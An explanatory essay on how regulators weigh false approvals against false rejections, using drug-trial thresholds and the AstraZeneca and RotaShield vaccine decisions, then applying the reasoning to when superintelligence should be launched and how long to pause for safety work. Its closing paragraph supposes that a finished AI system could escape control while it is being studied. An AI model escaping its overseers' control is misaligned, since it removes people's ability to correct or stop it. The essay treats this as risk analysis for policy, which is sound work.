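In a typical final-stage trial, half the patients take the new drug and half take a placebo or the existing treatment. By convention, the trial succeeds only if a useless drug would do as well by luck at most 2.5 per cent of the time. This false-positive rate is the chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. For a regulator deciding whether to block a drug, that mistake is a missed hazard rather than a false alarm. The convention came from factory quality control, and it is the same for a mild illness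 as for a cancer that kills nearly everyone who has it. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated which rate would do patients the least harm.

In their model, a drug either works or has side effects and no benefit. To compare the two possible mistakes, they used a study of ill health in the United States in 2010 and scored each disease as

severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people living with the disease)

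The years are weighted by how disabling the disease is. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. The same calculation gives 0.07 for the side effects of medical treatment, and this figure is used as the harm from any useless drug. Rejecting an effective drug for pancreatic cancer is therefore about ten times as bad, per patient, as approving a useless one.

A trial also does harm while it lasts. Some patients in it may be taking a useless drug, and each extra patient delays an effective drug for everybody else. Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed that a new drug is equally likely to work or not, then looked for the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected harm. Suppose useless drugs score 0 on average and effective ones score d, which grows with the size of the trial. The best pass mark is

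d/2 − ln(severity of disease / harm from a useless drug) / d

If approving a useless drug and rejecting an effective one were equally harmful, the test score required for approval would be halfway between the average scores of useless and effective drugs. The required score is lower for a worse disease, because rejecting an effective drug does more harm. For pancreatic cancer, where an effective drug scores 2.83 on average, the required score is 0.59, compared with the usual 1.96, and a useless drug would have a 27.9 per cent chance of passing.

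| Disease | Severity | Patients in each half of the trial | Best false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 1,373 | 14.6% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

The journal version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer, which differ little from the working paper's figures.

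If half of 1,000 new drugs for pancreatic cancer worked, the proposed standard would approve about 494 effective drugs and 139 useless ones. A conventional standard, using trials with a 90 per cent chance of detecting an effective drug, would approve 450 effective drugs and about 12 useless ones. The proposed standard would give patients 44 more effective drugs and about 127 more useless ones, which is worthwhile if missing an effective drug is ten times as bad as approving a useless one.

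The claim that 2.5 per cent is too lenient for prostate cancer is less certain, because the 1.2 per cent was calculated for a trial with 2,414 patients in each half. For the conventional trial just described, which has 1,345, the same formula gives a best rate of about 4 per cent for prostate cancer and 18 or 19 per cent for pancreatic cancer. The usual standard is therefore too strict for both in trials of that size. The FDA has also traditionally wanted two successful trials for many drugs, and a useless drug would pass both only about once in 1,600 attempts.

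### Objections to the calculation

Montazerhodjat and Lo count the whole burden of a disease as the harm from rejecting an effective drug. They should count only the harm that the drug could relieve, and few drugs for pancreatic cancer relieve anything close to the whole burden. If an effective drug relieved a tenth of the burden, their formulas would give a best false-positive rate of about 4 per cent instead of 27.9 per cent.

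The assumption that a drug has even odds of working matters just as much. If 60 per cent of new drugs for pancreatic cancer worked, they calculate, the regulator should be willing to approve 51.2 per cent of those that don't. If only 10 per cent worked, the formulas would give about 4 per cent again. Even odds are reasonable for drugs in general that have reached a final trial, but most drugs for pancreatic cancer have failed at that stage.

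A lower standard would also change which drugs companies bring forward. Suppose a company earns ten times the cost of a trial if the regulator approves its drug. At a false-positive rate of 2.5 per cent, testing a useless drug brings in, on average, a quarter of what the trial costs, so the company has a reason to drop a drug it doubts. At 27.9 per cent, the same trial brings in 2.8 times its cost. Companies would then test many more doubtful drugs, and the odds that a tested drug works would fall below even. The model treats those odds as fixed, so it leaves out this effect, which can weaken the case for a lenient standard.

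Companies would also have less reason to run large trials, and collecting the missing evidence after approval can be slow. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011 on condition that its maker run a trial to confirm the benefit. The trial found no benefit in 2019, and the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

Patients may give the two mistakes different weights from those based on disease burden. In *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis*, Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues (2023) used a survey in which people with heart failure chose between hypothetical devices with different risks and benefits. For a trial with 600 patients in each group, the best false-positive rate was 3.2 per cent, close to the usual 2.5 per cent. It could fall below 2.5 per cent for riskier devices or more cautious patients. Some of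 the researchers worked for the FDA, and device makers helped to fund the study. Lo, who worked on all three papers, has investments in biotechnology.

### How the FDA varies its standard

The FDA already relaxes its requirements for serious diseases without changing the 2.5 per cent threshold. Montazerhodjat and Lo list four FDA programmes that speed up review or let a company show an effect on a stand-in for the real benefit, such as a shrinking tumour instead of longer life. They found no mention of a different statistical threshold in the agency's descriptions of these programmes. If the FDA relies on a stand-in, it may approve far more than 2.5 per cent of useless drugs, since a drug can truly shrink tumours without helping anyone live longer.

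In January 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on Bayesian trials of drugs and biological products. In these trials, researchers state how likely the drug is to work before they begin, then update that probability with the results. Suppose a company and the agency agree that the trial succeeds if the probability reaches 97.5 per cent, or odds of 39 to 1. If the odds start even, the results must multiply them by 39, a multiplier called the Bayes factor. If earlier studies have already raised the odds to 3 to 1, a Bayes factor of 13 is enough.

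The FDA's draft guidance, which is not binding, makes it easier for a company to use earlier evidence if it can justify doing so. For example, a company testing a drug in children could use evidence from adults. The guidance mostly affects where the evidence may come from, and much less how sure the FDA has to be. It does not list error rates by disease. The agency's medical device division has had similar guidance since 2010.

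### Blood clots after the AstraZeneca vaccine

A regulator deciding whether to suspend a medicine has to work with whatever reports come in. In early 2021, European doctors saw people develop both blood clots and a shortage of platelets, the cells that help blood clot, soon after receiving AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. From 11 March, several countries suspended the vaccine, according to Brazete, Aguiar and colleagues (2021) in *Thrombotic events and COVID-19 vaccines*.

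A week later the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union, advised that the AstraZeneca vaccine's benefits still outweighed its risks. RAPS's *EMA judges AstraZeneca vaccine safe* quotes the agency's view that a causal link was "not proven, but is possible". The EMA's *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021) reports that doctors had recorded 12 cases of a rare clot in the veins of the brain among people under 50 in the fortnight after vaccination, when about 1.35 would normally have occurred.

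The agency warned that the normal rate was hard to estimate, partly because COVID-19 itself causes clots. But even if the true rate had been three times the estimate, the probability of 12 or more cases by chance would have been only about 1 in 1,000, so the evidence for a link was already strong in March.

By 4 April there were 169 reports of these brain clots among 34 million vaccinated people. The patients reviewed by Brazete and colleagues fell ill between 4 and 26 days after a first dose. At the normal rate they cite, 15 cases per million people a year, 34 million people would have only about 36 cases in 26 days, far fewer than were reported. Brazete and colleagues instead compare the reports with the normal rate over four months, five cases per million. That comparison shows no excess, because 34 million people would normally have about 170 cases in that time.

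Laboratory work also provided a mechanism by showing that patients had antibodies that activate platelets, as in a known reaction to the drug heparin. On 7 April the EMA concluded that a causal link between the AstraZeneca vaccine and the clots was at least a reasonable possibility, and it later estimated the risk of clots at about 1 in 100,000. In Britain, 19 of the 79 people with reported clots had died by the end of March, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *AstraZeneca Vaccine and Blood Clots*.

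Between March and April, the main change was in the evidence that the harm was real. How much that harm mattered depended on a person's age and how common COVID-19 was.

### One age group at three rates of infection

The European Medicines Agency's *AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine* describes how the agency compared clots with the hospital admissions, intensive care admissions and deaths that the vaccine would prevent. The agency made this comparison for each age group at monthly infection rates of 55, 401 and 886 per 100,000 people. In its charts, it assumed that the vaccine was 80 per cent effective and counted four months of protection.

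The risk of a clot for people in their twenties is about 1.9 per 100,000, according to the agency's figures. The table shows how serious COVID-19 would have to be for the vaccine to be worth that risk. Its last column is based on the illustrative assumptions that one in 500 infections at this age leads to intensive care and that people in their twenties catch the virus at the average rate.

| Monthly infections per 100,000 | When the EU had this rate | Infections prevented per 100,000 vaccinated | Share that must be as bad as a clot to break even | Intensive care admissions prevented |
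|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | September 2020 | 176 | 1 in 93 | 0.35 |
| 401 | March 2021 | 1,283 | 1 in 675 | 2.6 |
| 886 | January 2021 | 2,835 | 1 in 1,492 | 5.7 |

The vaccine causes more than five times as many clots as it prevents intensive care admissions at the lowest infection rate, but prevents three times as many admissions as it causes clots at the highest. The evidence about clots is the same in every row. When few people are catching the virus, little harm continues without the vaccine, so that evidence can justify withholding it from this age group.

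The EMA maintained that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks for adults of all ages. It set no age limit and left each country to consider its own infections and vaccine supplies. Germany, Italy, Spain and others set minimum ages between 50 and 60.

### Britain's age limits and the other vaccines

The Winton Centre's *Latest data from the MHRA on blood clots* (2021) explains a similar comparison for Britain. The centre, a University of Cambridge group that studies how to communicate risk, estimated how many intensive care admissions the vaccine would prevent over 16 weeks. The Guardian's *How the rate of ICU admissions prevented by having the AstraZeneca vaccine* (2021) gives figures for an infection rate of about 2 per 10,000 people a day, roughly Britain's in March. The last column below, calculated from those figures, shows how long a person could wait for a vaccine that doesn't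 carry the clot risk before the danger of going unprotected equalled the danger of a clot.

| Age | Intensive care admissions prevented per 100,000 | Serious harms per 100,000 | Longest worthwhile wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 22 weeks |
| 30–39 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 5 weeks |
| 40–49 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 10 days |
| 50–59 | 10.5 | 0.4 | 4 days |
| 60–69 | 14.1 | 0.2 | less than 2 days |

On 7 April British advisers recommended a different vaccine for healthy people under 30. A month later they raised the age to 40. By then infections had fallen to about 0.6 per 10,000 a day. At that rate, the vaccine would prevent 0.8 admissions among people in their thirties rather than 2.7, and 0.8 is also the table's figure for harm from clots. Further reports had increased the estimated risk of a clot, so the evidence had changed too, but the fall in infections alone was enough to raise the break-even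 age by about ten years.

Britain had other vaccines, and its advisers preferred them only if using them would not cause a substantial delay. As the Winton Centre points out, the clot risk comes once, at vaccination, but the benefit builds up for as long as protection lasts. Counting only sixteen weeks of benefit therefore understates it for anyone who has no other vaccine coming. Leaving out the infections that a vaccinated person doesn't pass on also understates the benefit.

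The table also casts doubt on suspending the vaccine for everyone in March. Among people in their sixties, a week's delay would lead to about 0.9 extra intensive care admissions per 100,000, while the vaccine would cause only 0.2 cases of serious harm per 100,000. The delay would also only postpone the clots unless doctors learned something in that time. Countries that already suspected a pattern by age would have done better to suspend the vaccine only for younger people.

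American officials had more to gain from a short halt. On 13 April the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended a pause for Janssen's vaccine, which uses similar technology, after six reports of clots. They lifted the pause ten days later and issued a new warning. The pause gave them time to tell doctors to avoid heparin, a standard treatment for clots, because it might make this kind worse. Americans also had plenty of other vaccines, so the pause did relatively little harm.

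In *Benefits and risks associated with different uses of the COVID-19 vaccine Vaxzevria*, Tran Kiem, Andronico and colleagues (2021) modelled what France would lose by restricting AstraZeneca's vaccine while other vaccines remained in use. Compared with stopping its use, giving it to people aged 55 and over would prevent 355 deaths among them and cause three. Offering it to all adults would prevent four deaths among people aged 18 to 29 and cause 12. In every age group, however, it would prevent more intensive care admissions than it caused. A regulator would therefore stop its use in the youngest adults if the decision were based on deaths, but not if it were based on intensive care admissions.

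Withholding the vaccine from young people to protect them from clots would also have harmed others, because unvaccinated young people would have spread the virus for longer. The model predicted 38,100 hospital admissions between May and September if all adults could have the vaccine, 42,400 if only those over 55 could, and 45,900 if nobody could. These predictions assume that other vaccines could not replace the unused doses. If they could, stopping would have done much less harm.

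Later studies reached different conclusions about young adults partly because they used different baselines. Gonzalez Dorta, Verbeeck and colleagues (2025), in *Utilising the Benefit Risk Assessment of Vaccines (BRAVE) toolkit*, found that the benefits outweighed the harm from clots at every age. They compared Europe in 2021 with the same year without this vaccine, and assumed that nobody who missed it would have had another one. This comparison is a fair measure of the vaccine's effect, but it exaggerates what a country with plenty of alternatives would have lost by dropping it. *A Quantitative Benefit–Risk Analysis of ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 Vaccine among People under 60*, which covered eight months in Italy, estimated that the vaccine would prevent 0.7 deaths (range 0.27 to 2.11) for each one it caused among people in their twenties, so it could have prevented either fewer or more deaths than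 it caused.

Many poorer countries had no such choice. Health Policy Watch's *EMA finds possible link between AstraZeneca vaccine and rare blood clots* reported in April 2021 that dozens of them relied almost entirely on this vaccine, while India was recording over 100,000 new infections a day. The same evidence of clots gave these countries a much weaker reason to stop using it.

### RotaShield in rich and poor countries

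The same problem had arisen two decades earlier with a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. The FDA approved the vaccine, RotaShield, in August 1998. In trials before approval, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants and one of about 4,600 given a placebo had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. The rate was more than twice as high with the vaccine, but with so few cases, the difference could easily have been due to chance.

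By July 1999 American doctors had reported 15 cases after vaccination, and the CDC recommended a suspension. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October. Later studies confirmed the link and put the risk at around 1 in 10,000. Within a year, the evidence of harm had gone from a hint in the trials to a strong association concentrated in the two weeks after the first dose.

Rotavirus killed only a few dozen American children a year, but it put more than 50,000 in hospital. That is over 1,000 of every 100,000 children born, while the vaccine would harm about 10. Judged by hospital stays alone, RotaShield was well worth using even in the United States. Officials also had to consider whether parents would lose faith in other vaccines, and whether a safer rotavirus vaccine was on its way. Reluctance to harm a healthy child by vaccinating may also have played a part.

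Worldwide, rotavirus was killing over 400,000 children a year, nearly all in poor countries. Suppose it kills 300 of every 100,000 children in such a country. If the vaccine prevents only half of those deaths, it saves 150 children. If it causes bowel blockages in ten of the 100,000, and half of those ten die because they cannot get surgery in time, it kills five. On these figures, evidence that the danger was real could not justify stopping vaccination, because the estimate already assumes that it was.

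The bioethicist Charles Weijer argued in 2000 that research on RotaShield should therefore continue in developing countries. Others objected that giving poor children a vaccine that rich countries had rejected as unsafe would be a double standard, and health ministries were reluctant to accept the vaccine. But a single standard can lead to different decisions where the disease is much deadlier. A stronger objection was that nobody knew how well RotaShield would work in the poorest countries, where other oral vaccines had often done worse, or how common the bowel problem would be there. This uncertainty was a reason to run more trials rather than abandon the vaccine.

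The manufacturer stopped making RotaShield, so a decision based on American conditions made it unavailable everywhere. Two replacements reached the United States in 2006 and 2008, each after a trial of more than 60,000 infants, and the World Health Organization recommended rotavirus vaccination for all countries in 2009. If RotaShield had prevented half the deaths among a tenth of the children at risk, it would have saved about 20,000 lives a year in the meantime. Poor countries often took many years to adopt new vaccines, so the actual number may have been smaller.

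The replacements also cause intussusception, at a rate of between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 100,000 American infants. Regulators accept that this harm is real but have kept both vaccines in use because the risk is lower than RotaShield's and the vaccines keep tens of thousands of children out of hospital each year.

### Where medicine is a poor model

Regulators could detect a clotting side effect that harms 1 person in 100,000 because millions of people took the vaccine separately. After a dozen cases, they could see that clots were more common among those people than normal. A disaster that would strike the whole world at once provides no separate cases to count and no unexposed group for comparison.

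The error rates that Montazerhodjat and Lo calculate are also averages over many decisions. If a regulator approves some useless drugs for pancreatic cancer, the effective ones can make up for them, and the regulator can withdraw the failures later. The harm from each mistake is limited to the patients who take the drug. If one mistake could kill everyone, no later success could make up for it, so a rule that works well on average over hundreds of drugs would be a poor guide.

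Doctors can also withhold a vaccine from people under 40 and give it to everyone else, because the clots affect only people who receive it. Governments cannot exempt one group from a worldwide danger in this way. Medicine also often has a tested alternative, which made the British and American decisions relatively easy.

In 1997, when surgeons were starting to transplant pig cells into people, researchers found that viruses carried in pigs' DNA could infect human cells in the laboratory. Transplant patients might have caught a new infection and passed it to the public. In October the FDA put these trials on hold, although no patient was known to have caught such a virus. It let some resume within months, once their sponsors could test patients for infection. Halting the trials on laboratory evidence alone did little harm because only a few patients were waiting for these treatments. The decision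 would have been much harder if the transplants had already been saving thousands of lives a year.

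## How much AI risk the lives lost to delay would justify

Only a few patients were waiting for pig-cell transplants, but if superintelligence could cure disease and ageing, everyone alive would be waiting for it. Bostrom says about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. In a 2026 paper, he calculates how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting to end most of those deaths sooner. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now. An impersonal view, which also counts people who may exist later, gives very different answers.

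### Launching now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07 per cent, the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. Let x be the probability of failure. Launching raises life expectancy if

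(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds when x is below about 97 per cent.

This is the earlier threshold C/(C + rL), for a technology whose catastrophe would also wipe out its benefits. Never launching the system deprives each person of 1,360 years of life if it is safe and saves each person 40 years if it is lethal. The threshold is therefore 1,360/(1,360 + 40), the same 97 per cent.

The cut-off is much lower if superintelligence relieves less harm. If it added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, launching would raise life expectancy only if the risk were below 33 per cent. Someone who initially puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent would then need evidence with a Bayes factor of only 4.5 to justify a permanent ban, compared with about 300 in the earlier case.

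### Choosing when to launch

A permanent ban is an extreme alternative, and few people want one. Developers could instead wait while researchers make the system safer, although people would go on dying in the meantime. The background hazard is the yearly risk that people face while the technology is withheld. Bostrom sets it at 1/40, or 2.5 per cent, to match a life expectancy of 40 years. He assumes that safety work lowers the risk of a failed launch by a fixed percentage each year, and finds the date that gives people the most years of life. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

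(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly risk of death before the launch, m₁ is the risk after a successful one, and r is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the danger. The table gives some results calculated from this formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
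| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits are justified when safety work progresses at a moderate rate. If progress is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to be worth the deaths, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, no steady rate of progress justifies waiting more than ten years.

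A temporary halt therefore needs much less evidence than a ban, even if both would leave the same diseases uncured. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, waiting is better whenever the risk is above 19 per cent. The person who initially puts the risk at 10 per cent would need a Bayes factor of only about 2 to support a delay, compared with 300 to support a ban.

Bostrom then changes the value of the years gained. When the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. A discount rate of 3 per cent raises it to 11.3 years, because the distant centuries count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait drops to 6.7 years.

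Extra years may also be worth less to someone who already expects many. Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling the rest of their life and dying immediately. Bostrom allows for this with a standard function in which the value of x years is proportional to x^0.74, which raises the wait to about 8.4 years. He took the exponent from health economics research on ordinary lifespans, so it is unclear whether it applies to a life of 1,400 years.

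### Pausing once the system exists

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Bostrom expects moderate progress while researchers can study only weaker systems, then a burst lasting weeks or months once they can examine the finished system. Progress would stay fast for perhaps another year and then slow as the easier problems ran out.

Suppose a finished system would have a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone if its developers launched it at once. If they wait, safety work lowers the risk at a rate of 90 per cent a year for six months, 50 per cent a year for the next 12 months, and 10 per cent a year after that. By the rule in the table, the developers should wait through the first two stages, which brings the risk down to 4.7 per cent after 18 months. They should then launch, because any risk below 19 per cent is low enough when safety work lowers it by only 10 per cent a year.

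In Bostrom's models, a pause like this one, lasting months or a few years, is often best. In some of them, it is best to speed up development first to reach the stage at which safety research goes fastest. He summarizes this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, the system would normally be ready in five years, but for one level of initial risk the best launch date is after only 1.3 years.

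This advice depends on developers being willing to pause once they have a finished system and able to control it while they study it. Bostrom also notes that systems just short of superintelligence could make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people make biological weapons. If they doubled the background hazard, the best pause would be somewhat shorter.

In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. Its risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, which averages 50 per cent. Each time safety work reduces the risk by another fifth, the developers test the system, and its chance of failing equals its current risk. After the first reduction, the average risk is 40 per cent. A pass lowers the estimate to 24 per cent, and a failure raises it to 64 per cent.

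A system with a 10 per cent risk is 18 times as likely to pass a test as one with a 95 per cent risk, but only 1.1 times as likely as one with a 20 per cent risk. The tests are therefore good at identifying very dangerous systems but poor at telling a fairly safe one from a moderately dangerous one. Even so, launching early after repeated passes and late after repeated failures gives better results than fixing the date in advance. The deaths that continue during the wait help determine how much risk is acceptable, and the tests show whether the system is likely to meet that standard. The policy works only if the people in charge are willing to delay the launch after a failed test.

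### One person's survival and humanity's

A simpler calculation, which is not one of Bostrom's, shows how much depends on whose survival counts. Suppose the risk of launching starts at 50 per cent and falls at a continuous rate of 10 per cent a year. Let h be the background hazard. The chance of surviving both a wait of t years and the launch is

e^(−ht) × (1 − 0.5e^(−0.1t))

This is highest if the launch takes place when the risk has fallen to h/(h + 0.1).

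For an individual with a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, the best time to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen to 20 per cent, after about nine years. If the aim is instead to keep humanity in existence, and the yearly risk of extinction from other causes is 0.1 per cent, the best time is when the risk from AI has fallen to 1 per cent, after about 39 years.

| Launch date | Risk at launch | Chance that an individual survives the wait and the launch | Chance that humanity does |
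|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After 9 years | 20% | 64% | 79% |
| After 39 years | 1% | 37% | 95% |

Two people could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree by 30 years about when to launch it. Waiting until the later date would raise humanity's chance of survival by 16 percentage points, but most people alive today would die before then.

However, 2.5 per cent is too high for the near future. If 62 million of 8 billion people die each year, the yearly risk of death is about 0.8 per cent. The two figures are consistent because people now alive will die at a faster rate as they grow older, but a constant 2.5 per cent overstates deaths at the start of the wait by a factor of about three. At a constant 0.8 per cent, the best time to launch is after 19 years, when the AI risk is about 7 per cent. The best time for people alive today lies somewhere between the results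 for the two rates, so Bostrom's assumption of a constant death rate makes an early launch look better than it is.

The best launch date also varies by person. Someone aged about 80, with perhaps a 5 per cent chance of dying each year, would do best with a launch after four years, at an AI risk of one in three. A healthy 25-year-old would want to wait far longer. Bostrom accepts that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier date. He argues that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off should therefore set an earlier date, partly because they cannot wait for better odds.

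He considers an argument for the opposite conclusion, that people who reach about 70 have already had a full life, so the interests of the young should come first. He replies that old age adds little to some people's lives because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. That is a fair reply if the cures arrive, but the young would still lose more ordinary years of life if the launch failed.

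### Counting future generations

Taking an impersonal view in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom reached a very different conclusion, that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. He argued that if people eventually settle other star systems, their descendants could live in enormous numbers for billions of years. Each second of delay would lose a vast number of possible lives, but extinction would lose all of them, and ten million years is only 1 per cent of a billion.

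On this view, the 62 million deaths a year hardly affect how much evidence is needed to justify a temporary halt. The possibility that the halt becomes permanent matters much more, since a civilisation that never develops advanced technology would also lose most of that future. A halt that lowered the risk of extinction by five percentage points would do more harm than good if it had a 6 per cent chance of becoming permanent. Bostrom thinks this danger is greatest under a strictly enforced worldwide ban, because development could not continue anywhere else.

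The 39-year delay in the table follows a rule that Binder published in 2021. Under this rule, humanity should wait as long as each year of safety research raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger percentage than the yearly risk of extinction from everything else. The rule implies that if this background risk never falls to zero, humanity should eventually launch, however dangerous the system is, because it would otherwise be sure to die out. It also implies that a government that cares mainly about its own survival should launch sooner than humanity as a whole would want. If such a government faces a 1 per cent yearly risk of destruction, it should accept a 9 per cent risk from AI.

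Nobody knows whether 0.1 per cent is the right background hazard for humanity. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000, so almost all of that 0.1 per cent would have to come from dangers that people create, such as engineered diseases. If the true figure were 0.01 per cent, humanity should wait about 62 years and launch at a risk of 0.1 per cent. Anyone who says we need superintelligence to protect us from other disasters should therefore give evidence about how likely those disasters are.

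### Whether faster growth makes extinction less likely

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones treated the benefit of AI as economic growth. In his main example, AI makes people 10 per cent richer each year but carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, and they can stop using it at any time. At the start, a year of life is worth six times a person's yearly consumption. People should keep using AI until it is worth ten times their yearly consumption, because from then on the 1 per cent risk outweighs the extra 10 per cent.

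In Jones's model, how long people should run AI depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If doubling a person's income always adds the same amount to their well-being, people should run AI for 40 years, accepting a 33 per cent risk of extinction to become 55 times richer. If extra income loses its value somewhat faster, they should stop after four or five years, at a total risk of about 4 per cent. Richer people have more to lose and less to gain from becoming richer still. But wealth does not make a longer life less valuable, so, as Bostrom notes, the acceptable risk in the model rises greatly if AI also reduces death rates.

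Trammell and Aschenbrenner question whether growth and survival must conflict. They begin with a model in which the yearly risk of extinction depends only on how advanced technology is. Suppose the world must pass through a dangerous stage, with a risk of 0.2 per cent a year, before it has enough protection to be safe. If that takes 100 years, the total risk is 18 per cent. If all technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the risk is 9.5 per cent. If progress stops partway through, the danger continues until a catastrophe happens. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains an earlier version of the argument in a similar way, saying that faster growth makes each year riskier but may reduce the number of risky years.

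Growing wealth may also eventually reduce the risk, because richer people should be willing to give up more consumption for safety. The risk could then rise at first and later fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Aschenbrenner runs an investment fund that specialises in AI.

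The argument is a good reply to the claim that stopping all progress would be safe, but it is a much weaker case for speeding up AI, because the result is about advancing every technology together, including vaccines and other protection. If safety depends partly on things that faster growth does not speed up, such as treaties, acceleration can be disastrous. In one example, protection improves at a rate that does not depend on growth. Humanity then has some chance of surviving indefinitely if technology grows slowly enough, but none if it grows faster.

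The danger from a new technology may also come from developing it, rather than from living at a given level of technology. If each dangerous experiment carries a fixed risk, running the experiment sooner doesn't change that risk, and only never running it avoids the risk. The risk of launching superintelligence is largely of this kind, but launching sooner increases it if safety research needs time. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* adds that if AI could soon transform the world, spending a few years developing protective technologies first might be very valuable.

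Another objection, from a comment on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, is that the argument probably fails if the danger ahead is high enough compared with today's. If the present risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, a world that stopped here could expect to last about 10,000 years, which might be better than hurrying through a stage that few worlds would survive. The hope that richer societies will pay for safety also depends on cooperation. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) says a lack of coordination could prevent that spending. A company that spends more on safety than its rivals may fall behind them.

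### Whether AI would deliver the cures

The 97 per cent cut-off depends on superintelligence extending life by centuries. No evidence from existing AI systems can establish that, so the table adapts Bostrom's formulas to uncertain or smaller benefits, with a risk that starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. Where the benefit is uncertain, the table assumes that people live their remaining 40 years if life extension fails to appear.

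| What a safe launch brings | Cut-off for launching now rather than never | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years for certain | 97% | 9 years | 19% |
| A 1 in 10 chance of 1,400 years | 77% | 12 years | 15% |
| A 1 in 100 chance of 1,400 years | 25% | 22 years | 5% |
| 60 years for certain | 33% | 20 years | 6% |

A cure for ageing would be so valuable that a 10 per cent chance of AI finding one gives nearly the same best launch date as certainty. Merely doubting that AI will cure ageing therefore weakens the case for an early launch only slightly. To reject that case, a sceptic would have to think a cure very unlikely or expect a modest benefit, in which case waiting about 20 years is better.

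The time needed for clinical trials after the launch makes even less difference. If everyone had to wait 20 years for the treatments, the 97 per cent cut-off would fall only to 95 per cent, because those who survived would still gain more than a thousand years. The result therefore depends heavily on a few people living extremely long lives. The last row of the table is more relevant to someone who gives extra centuries little weight.

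Narrower AI, built to do medical research but not to outperform people at everything, might deliver some of the cures with less danger. If there were an even chance that people would get the same long lives without superintelligence, the highest risk that would justify launching it now rather than never would be 49 per cent. In the simpler survival calculation, if better medicine only halved an individual's yearly risk of death, from 2.5 to 1.25 per cent, the best wait before launch would rise from nine years to 15, and the risk at launch would fall from 20 to 11 per cent.

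Bostrom agrees that progress against ageing would justify a longer delay. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 per cent within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching. He treats this as a variation on his main models and does not estimate how likely it is. Several commenters on his paper considered the missing estimate a serious omission. He expects large reductions in mortality to come slowly, because new treatments need long trials and then have to reach people around the world.

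### Whether a pause would buy safety

Waiting helps only if safety research makes progress, and nobody has measured how quickly it reduces the risk of catastrophe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power between serving customers, building stronger systems and making them safer. The model's figures come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that put the probability of catastrophe at 75 per cent if development goes ahead at full speed. On these figures, the laboratory could halve the risk about every three months if it devoted all its computing power to safety.

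If that rate were right, and an individual's yearly risk of death were 2.5 per cent, it would be best to wait a little under two years and launch at a risk of about 1 per cent. If safety research were a tenth as productive, the best wait would be nearly ten years and the remaining risk about 8 per cent. If it were a hundredth as productive, the best wait would be 16 years and the remaining risk almost 60 per cent. Better evidence about how productive safety research is could therefore change the decision as much as better evidence about the danger.

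Gan also distinguishes the danger of building a stronger system from the danger of having the present one in use. A pause stops only the first. If a finished system could escape control while researchers were studying it, Bostrom's late pause would be less attractive than his models suggest, and an earlier pause might be safer.

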